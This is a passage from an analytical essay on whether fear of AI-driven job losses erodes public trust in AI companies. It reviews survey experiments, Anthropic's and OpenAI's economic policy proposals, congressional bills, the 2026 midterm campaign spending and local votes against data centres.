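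*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the only one of these experiments that included a question about action against technology companies. In late 2024, people in the United States, Germany and Italy read an invented political statement about AI and automation that was hopeful, gloomy or balanced, while a control group read nothing. The gloomy statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the hopeful one lowered it by 2.6.

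Support for "constraints on big tech", meaning stronger regulation or breaking up the companies, rose by similar small amounts after all three statements. If fear of job loss were turning people against technology companies, support should have risen most after the gloomy statement. This is evidence against a strong effect, but the increases were barely statistically significant, and a short text by an imaginary politician may not frighten people much. Big tech also includes companies whose main business isn't AI.

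When Battiston and colleagues asked people whether they would sign a petition on the subject, 43% said yes, but only about 3% signed. The hopeful and balanced statements made people less willing to sign, and none of the statements made people's views more extreme. The researchers argue that these results help explain why parties had not made AI a major issue. The results also suggest that many people hold their opinions about AI too weakly to act on them.

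Messages about job loss can still hurt AI companies by putting off their customers. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, a Melbourne Institute working paper, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed managers one of three two-minute videos, which summarised evidence that AI displaces workers, described AI's productivity benefits, or listed neutral facts about AI developers. About two-thirds of managers who saw the displacement video were less keen to use or promote AI than the average manager who saw the neutral one. If the video had no effect, that share would have been half.

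The managers also planned to employ fewer people, so the video seems to have made them more cautious about both staff and software. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because most of the managers were already optimistic about AI.

The table shows the outcome in each experiment that comes closest to trust in AI companies.

| Experiment | Who took part | Closest outcome to trust in AI companies | What changed |
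|---|---|---|---|
| Granulo and colleagues | 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States | Trust in democracy | Lower after bad news than after good news |
| Ladreit | 2,977 Americans | Support for taxing and regulating firms | Nothing, on average |
| Golin and Rauh | 4,284 American workers | Trust in politicians | Higher after good news |
| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 Americans, Germans and Italians | Support for constraints on big tech | Slightly higher after good or bad news |
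| Merritt and colleagues | About 2,000 British and American managers | Willingness to use or promote AI at work | Much lower after bad news |

### Other reasons to distrust AI companies

Americans have other worries about AI besides jobs. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In Anthropic's survey, job loss was the most common fear, but 56% worried about people becoming mentally dependent on AI and 52% about misinformation, according to the crypto news site Coinlive.

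The number of people who share a worry doesn't show how much distrust it causes. Almost everyone might worry about jobs without blaming AI companies, while a smaller group might distrust them intensely over privacy. A retired parent who dislikes what a chatbot says to her son has a reason to distrust its maker even though she has no job to lose.

In its survey, Anthropic asked the same people about all their worries and about their trust in AI companies. The data could be used to check whether people who worry about jobs trust those companies less than people who have all the same worries except that one. This would still be a correlation, but it would be more useful than a comparison of separate polls.

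Concern about concentrated wealth and power may be the strongest rival explanation for distrust, because the CBS poll found that most Americans think AI companies want more power. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* argues that AI's need for computing has concentrated capital and given the technology industry a stronger interest in controlling its regulators. People could object to that concentration and influence even if AI created millions of jobs.

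Worries about jobs and about wealth are hard to separate. Compare the Cloud's *UK public fears AI will mostly benefit investors and large companies* reports that finding from a King's College London study. In King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), 59% of the public and 51% of employers expected companies to put their savings from AI into more AI instead of hiring people for new roles. People who think this way may object more to someone else keeping the money than to losing work. If so, the same number of job losses would cause less distrust in a country that shared the gains more widely.

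### Who gets the blame?

Workers who lose a job to AI could blame the company that made it, the employer that bought it or the government that allowed it. So far, few have had to decide whom to blame. Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* reports that 21% of US employees told Gallup in early 2026 that their employer had laid people off, but that workers didn't see AI as the reason.

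The evidence on employers is mixed. Ladreit's readers were fairly forgiving of a company that automated, but they were reading about someone else's job. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in late 2023 and sorted them into four groups by their beliefs. The largest group, 37.5%, thought that a company using AI would profit while workers lost jobs and pay and customers got worse products at higher prices. The questions were about a company that uses AI, not one that develops it.

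A further 33.5% thought AI would mostly make workers better at their jobs, 17% didn't know what it would do, and 12% expected little effect. So more than 60% did not share the harshest view, at least in 2023. The data are old for this subject because they predate AI agents and most announced AI layoffs.

People can also blame others who had nothing to do with the job losses. Borwein and colleagues note that populist parties blamed trade, offshoring and migration after earlier waves of automation. In their survey, the most pessimistic group was more likely to want less immigration than people who thought AI helps workers. Ladreit found that people who said they had already lost a job to robots or foreign competition were also more likely to support restrictions on trade and immigration, but not when they read in the article that machines had caused the layoffs. So AI companies may escape some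 of the blame if employers call AI layoffs "restructuring".

Some people also blame governments. Two-thirds of Americans in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. One of them, a science teacher in Utah, complained that his administration was letting the companies do whatever they wanted. She was criticizing both the president and the companies, so a poll question that let her name only one would miss part of her complaint.

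Some companies are both AI developers and employers, with barely any distinction between the two roles. Microsoft sells AI and has cut thousands of jobs. When it cut 4,800 positions, it insisted that AI wasn't replacing those workers, according to a Fox Business headline. A worker who doesn't believe that can blame Microsoft both for developing AI and for cutting jobs.

Researchers could learn more by asking people directly who they would blame if AI took their job. One registered experiment, *AI Survey France*, will give some workers personalised information and then ask about their job fears and their trust in management, but its listed outcomes don't include trust in AI companies.

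### Do the companies' own warnings hurt them?

In March 2026, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reports that several of those executives privately feared a backlash strong enough to produce a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. The article suggests that warnings help companies raise money by making the technology sound powerful, but frighten the people who are supposed to use it.

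A warning damages trust in this way only if it makes people more afraid for jobs and that fear makes them trust the company less. The evidence for the first step is weak. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024 they told some of 2,440 Americans that experts expected AI that could replace workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Only the 2060 date made people significantly more worried about losing their jobs, perhaps because it seemed the most believable. The warnings hardly changed people's views on retraining, a basic income or other policies.

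One warning in a survey is much weaker than years of headlines, though. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average US worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. If that were accurate, about 33 million people would lose their jobs. Employers have blamed AI for only a tiny fraction of that many job cuts, so most of this fear can't come from personal experience of AI layoffs. News coverage, company statements and people's own use of the tools are more likely sources, but the surveys can't show how much each contributes.

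When AI companies warn of mass job losses, they may also be telling people what they already believe. In the King's College London survey, 57% of the British public expected AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates and cause widespread unemployment. 56% thought it at least fairly likely that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, which is Dario Amodei's forecast. The question didn't name him, so the result doesn't depend on whether people trust him. Only 25% believed a forecast that AI would create nearly twice as many jobs worldwide as it eliminated.

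There is no clear sign that warning the public about job losses makes a company less trusted than its rivals. Average trust in AI brands peaked five months after Amodei's forecast. In Morning Consult's figures, about 35% of people with an opinion distrusted Anthropic and 42% distrusted OpenAI. But young adults in the CNBC poll distrusted Amodei slightly more than Sam Altman. People who know Anthropic may like it for other reasons, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the warnings.

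Candour about job losses could help a company in the long run. If large job losses come, people will probably be angrier at companies that promised new jobs than at companies that warned them. But a warning may seem less candid when it comes with a sales pitch or a political message. Alex Karp of Palantir said on CNBC that AI would reduce the economic and political power of highly educated, mostly Democratic voters, and then argued that military needs justified the disruption.

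In an experiment by Merritt and colleagues, managers who saw evidence of job displacement became less keen on AI, which casts doubt on the theory that warnings about job losses are good advertising. Executives who decide on large contracts may react differently, because they would see more of the savings and less of the distress. But a company that persuades a chief executive to buy its software still needs managers to use it.

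### The missing experiment

No study has tested whether fear of job loss causes distrust of AI companies, or whether distrust causes the fear. The newest relevant trial is *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), registered in June 2026 with a planned 1,500 participants. Each participant will watch one of three videos, on how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated economic idea. The researchers will measure expectations about jobs and support for redistribution and AI regulation, but trust in AI companies isn't among the main outcomes, so the trial won't settle the question. The registry entry has no results.

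Before the trial's questions on wealth and taxes, half the participants will learn that AI may increase the returns to owning businesses, software and data centres, and that richer households own most of these. The results could show whether learning this changes people's views on taxing capital. The researchers could also find out whether it changes trust in AI companies by adding just one question.

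An experiment with four groups could test whether fear of job loss causes distrust of AI companies, whether distrust causes the fear, and what effect companies' own warnings have. The first group would read a forecast by an AI company's chief executive that many jobs will be lost, the second the same forecast from an independent economist, the third a story about an AI company's privacy breach that doesn't mention jobs, and the fourth something neutral about AI. Everyone would then answer the same questions about jobs and about trust in AI companies.

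If both forecasts lowered trust compared with the neutral text, job fear would be a cause of distrust. If only the chief executive's forecast did, people would be reacting to who made it. If the privacy story made people expect more job losses, distrust would be increasing job fear. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in trust from 30% to 25%, the researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group, or 5,000 in all, less than half the number in Battiston and colleagues' study.

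Such an experiment would measure what people think a few minutes after reading a text. To learn how real job losses affect trust in AI companies, researchers would have to survey the same workers before and after their employers replaced some of them with AI, and compare their answers with those of similar workers whose employers did not.

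## What do people want done about AI job losses, and how have companies and politicians responded?

Most Americans want the government to protect workers from AI job losses, even at some cost to technology companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have published plans that include new taxes on their own industry, and members of Congress have introduced several bills, but little of what they propose has taken effect. Voters have done more to stop data centres than to protect jobs. No published survey shows that the companies' plans have increased public trust in them.

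### What people choose

*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports the results of a March 2026 survey of 6,594 Americans by the polling firm Blue Rose Research. The survey made people choose between goals, so they could not say they wanted jobs protected without giving something else up.

| Question | Most popular answer | Alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should the government put first? | Help for workers who lose jobs to AI: 58% | Incentives for tech companies to innovate: 20% | 22% |
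| How should tech companies' AI profits be treated? | Limit them and make companies financially responsible for lost jobs: 55% | Let companies earn what the market allows: 24% | 21% |
| What kind of help should come first? | New jobs: 54% | Cash: 17%; no intervention: 15% | 14% |
| Who should pay for it? | Companies that profit most from AI: 49% | People with over $50 million: 27% | 25% |

Trump voters gave the same answers as the whole sample, by smaller margins on the first two questions and a larger one on the third. They preferred help for workers by 50% to 24%, and corporate responsibility for lost jobs by 46% to 30%. They also said the companies that profit most from AI should pay, by 50% to 20%.

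The wording favoured these results. The option to help workers mentioned new jobs and health care, while the alternative described companies profiting "while eliminating jobs in the US". More people would probably have chosen innovation if the question had mentioned better medicines or cheaper services. The question about who should pay had no option to oppose the programme altogether.

Blue Rose also has a political interest. The same document ranks more than a thousand videos by how much they raise support for Democrats, and attacks on AI companies rank highest. One sample script tells viewers that AI is "projected" to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, far more than most economists expect. Blue Rose also found that 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year, but only 52% were concerned about losing one for any reason. Since losing a job for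 any reason includes losing it to AI, mentioning AI seems to add some worry by itself.

The AP-NORC poll mentioned earlier, which was more neutrally worded, supports the main finding. It asked 2,140 adults to rate each government priority separately. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten thought protecting workers was extremely or very important, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. People could rate everything highly, so the poll doesn't measure how much innovation they would give up to protect workers.

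In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). But when Anthropic asked Americans in late 2025 what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, only 27% put slowing development in their top three, compared with 47% for legal liability for harm.

People have little confidence that politicians will do any of this well. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters trusted their own party more. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in April which party would do better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Almost everyone picked a side, so the poll doesn't show how many would have preferred to pick neither.

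### What Anthropic proposes

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* that ties the government's response to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for more Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for companies that keep and retrain staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, aid for the worst-hit industries, payments for people whose benefits have run out |
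| Above past peaks | Possibly basic income, public wealth funds, and taxes on AI use, consumption or capital gains |

Anthropic recommends the measures in the first two rows but calls those in the last row candidates for research. If unemployment reached 10%, it would also support rules that slow companies in replacing workers, as long as the rules apply to every company, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found the same problem in their model of competing companies.

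The unemployment rate is an awkward trigger for government action because it doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work. In the earlier example of ten million white-collar workers losing their jobs, unemployment reached only 7.7% if four million of them stopped looking, so a government that waited for 10% would do too little. Anthropic accepts that officials should also watch labor force participation, wages and workers' share of income, but it doesn't say what level of any of these should trigger a response.

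Alongside the framework, Anthropic committed $350 million. According to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, $200 million will pay for research on which policies work, and $150 million for fellowships that help people early in their careers bring AI to American communities. About 1,000 fellows will coach non-profit organisations (Gamboa, 2026, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*). Almost none of the money will go directly to people who have lost jobs.

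Anthropic also says it trains its business customers' staff and encourages those customers to decide in advance how to use the time AI saves, so that they don't simply cut jobs. In the framework, it doesn't promise to avoid layoffs itself or to turn away customers who want to cut staff.

### What OpenAI proposes

OpenAI published its own paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, on 6 April 2026. Its central idea is a public wealth fund. AI companies would provide the initial money, the fund would invest it for the long term, and Americans would receive the returns as dividends, according to Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*.

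OpenAI also suggests trials of a four-day week without a pay cut, and incentives for employers to keep and retrain workers. According to the AI news site The Decoder, it wants higher capital gains taxes on top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings because the United States raises much of its revenue from payrolls, which would shrink if AI did more of the work. It proposes that safety-net spending rise automatically in bad times, so displaced workers wouldn't have to wait for Congress to act.

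Sam Altman called OpenAI's paper a starting point and not a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). That makes it hard to hold the company to any of the paper's proposals. Anthropic's plan is more specific about timing, but both companies leave the expensive parts to future governments.

### Is the money enough?

Anthropic's $350 million is about two days of revenue at its latest pace, and about $1 for every $2,600 the company has committed to spend, mostly on computing. If ten million people lost their jobs, it would come to $35 each.

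The comparison with computing is a little unfair, because Anthropic expects to earn back its computing costs from customers, but not a donation. Anthropic also made a small operating loss in the third quarter. Still, the comparison shows that a gift of this size can't compensate people for mass unemployment, whatever the motive.

Anthropic largely agrees. It says voluntary action can't replace a government response that holds every company to the same standard, and that Anthropic is "ready and willing" to pay its fair share. Newsday reports that Dario Amodei suggested paying for a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes.

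Critics object to the companies' influence as well as to the sums. A researcher who studies the donations of the very rich told the Associated Press that "the fox can't guard the henhouse", meaning that the public should decide what AI companies owe it. Anthropic's research fund is open to this criticism because Anthropic will pay for studies that judge its own proposals. Having independent economists choose the projects and publish every result would help.

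### Reporting AI layoffs

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI and how many jobs they had left unfilled. The employers would also report AI-related hiring and retraining, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

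Today's figures cover only announced cuts, so counting unfilled jobs would make them much more complete. But employers would still have to decide which cuts AI had caused, and even the managers who choose the cuts may not know. Anthropic suggests collecting facts that are easier to observe, such as how heavily each firm uses AI and how productive its workers are. Researchers could then compare hiring across firms without relying on employers' explanations.

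Senators introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* on 5 November 2025, and it went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee, according to Congress's official record of the bill. It was one of six bills on AI's labour market effects that members of Congress introduced in the year to mid-March 2026, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*. The others include the Workforce of the Future Act and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act.

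None of the six appears to have become law. A selective tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026), current to 3 August, lists only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will expire, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Insuring people's wages

Wage insurance helps people who find new work at lower pay. Suppose an analyst who earned $80,000 takes a job paying $50,000. A scheme that covered half the difference would pay her $15,000 a year for a limited time, which would make it easier to accept the job instead of searching for months. Anthropic cites an American study in which wage insurance paid for itself, because people returned to work sooner, paid more tax and claimed less unemployment benefit. The company also acknowledges less encouraging results from Canada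 and Germany.

Wage insurance helps only people who find new jobs. Unemployment in the United States has usually risen because hiring slumped, and in a slump most displaced workers would have no new wage to top up. Schemes also cap their payments. With a cap of $10,000 a year, Citrini's imaginary product manager, whose pay drops from $180,000 to $45,000, would recover about 7% of the loss.

### Taxing AI

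A tax on AI could apply to the amount of computing a company uses, the text its models process or its revenue. It would raise money for displaced workers and make replacing people more expensive. A general tax on capital would also raise money but would do less to discourage an employer from replacing staff.

A tax on AI use would fall equally on helpful and harmful uses. A hospital that uses AI to write up nurses' notes would pay the same rate as an insurer that uses it to replace its claims staff. Taxing only the uses that replace people would fix this, but officials would have to identify those uses, which is also the difficulty with layoff reports.

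A modest tax wouldn't raise much at today's sales, either. A 10% tax on Anthropic's current sales would bring in $6.8 billion a year, or $680 for each of ten million displaced workers. If AI did replace that many people, the industry's sales would probably be much larger, and so would the tax revenue.

### Giving the public a stake

If income shifts from workers to the owners of AI companies, one response is to make everyone an owner. OpenAI would do this through the national fund. Anthropic prefers individual accounts that could hold shares in AI companies, building on the accounts the federal government already opens for newborn children.

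Public stakes in AI companies would pay off slowly. If a public fund had owned 5% of Anthropic in June 2026, when the company was worth $965 billion, each of America's 276 million adults would have had a stake of about $175. At a 4% annual payout, that would have paid $7 a year. The stakes would need to be far larger, or the companies far more valuable, to replace anyone's salary. Anthropic concedes that the accounts it proposes wouldn't cushion job losses in the near term, but argues for starting them early so they have time to grow.

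### Paying people cash

A universal basic income would pay every adult a regular sum, whether or not they work. It would reach people whom unemployment insurance misses, such as new graduates and freelancers. It would also keep people spending, which would weaken the spiral Citrini describes.

Giving every American adult $1,000 a month would cost $3.3 trillion a year, more than a quarter of all US wages, and most of it would go to people who still had jobs. Limiting the payments to ten million displaced workers would cut the cost to $120 billion a year, but officials would have to decide who qualified. Cash is also unpopular. In Blue Rose's survey, even Harris voters preferred new jobs to direct payments by 57% to 21%.

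### Jobs in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates from both parties campaigned on AI job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

Polls differ on how much this mattered. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the political organisation Higher Ground Institute. But in a survey by the Republican firm Cygnal, AI came last among the factors driving people's votes, at 1%, as reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

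Both results can be right if NBC asked voters to rate AI by itself and Cygnal asked them to pick their main reason, since someone who voted mostly because of prices could also call AI a major factor. However, when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at a Newsweek event that voters felt the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. This fits the evidence that job fears are part of a broader unease.

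### What the campaign money bought

According to Gage, AI campaign groups spent $72.3 million on the elections, most of it from super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums but can't coordinate their spending with candidates. Groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that want stricter rules or less power for the industry spent $44.4 million. Another figure in circulation, $250 million, is larger because it includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*).

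AI companies and their leaders funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says that its money can't be used to influence the election of any candidate, but Gage reports that Amodei and some Anthropic researchers gave separately to super PACs linked to the non-profit. The two sides mostly disagreed over safety rules and whether federal law should override state law, not over what to do for displaced workers.

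Much of the money went into the primaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two largest networks spent $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York. Bores lost, but said the spending had drawn attention to the issue.

Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists. Public First's network provides better evidence of whether the money changed votes, because it supported candidates from both parties. Of the network's candidates that Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. That looks much more like a national swing to the Democrats than an effect of the spending.

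Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI didn't decide most people's votes in the election, but that strong AI legislation is now much more likely. With 56 seats, Senate Democrats would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Hashim expects the early legislation to focus on safety testing, so help for displaced workers may have to wait.

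### Why voters rejected data centres

Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter, and those in Perry, Ohio, placed conditions on large data-centre companies that want tax breaks, according to Merchant's *A generative election* (2026).

These places don't represent the whole country, because enough people there already objected to data centres to get a measure on the ballot. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters in its exit polls also opposed building a data centre in their own community.

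Job losses can't explain all of this opposition. Opponents complain about higher electricity bills and air pollution, and *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) adds water use and heat. A retired homeowner who has never worried about AI taking her job may still vote against a data centre that could raise her bills. The measures are therefore good evidence that people dislike living near data centres, but weak evidence of how many distrust AI companies because of jobs.

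A local ban also does little to protect local office workers, because an insurer in Ohio can replace its claims staff using computers in Texas. Bans would slow automation only if they spread widely enough to make computing scarce and expensive everywhere. That is possible. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned US data-centre expansion. Bans would also mean fewer construction jobs, which are among the clearest gains that AI has brought American workers so far.

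### Has any of this changed trust?

There is no good evidence that the companies' plans have raised or lowered trust in them. Anthropic's survey, in which 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, took place in late 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI published their plans. Anthropic intends to repeat the survey. Gallup found a slight fall in trust in 2026, but this is weak evidence of the plans' effect because its question covers all businesses and most people have probably never heard of either plan.

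Higher trust in Anthropic's next survey wouldn't show that the plans had worked, because an election, a record share sale and new models have all happened since the first survey. A survey experiment could isolate the plans' effect by describing the $350 million commitment to a random half of the sample and then asking everyone about trust. It could also test whether people respond differently to a donation, a promise to support higher taxes and a tax the companies already pay.

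Blue Rose's results suggest that reassurance alone won't help. Only 26% of Americans trusted leaders in government and technology who say that AI won't cause widespread job losses, and 67% distrusted them. The claim that AI will make the economy more productive for everyone did somewhat better, with 36% trusting it and 56% distrusting it.
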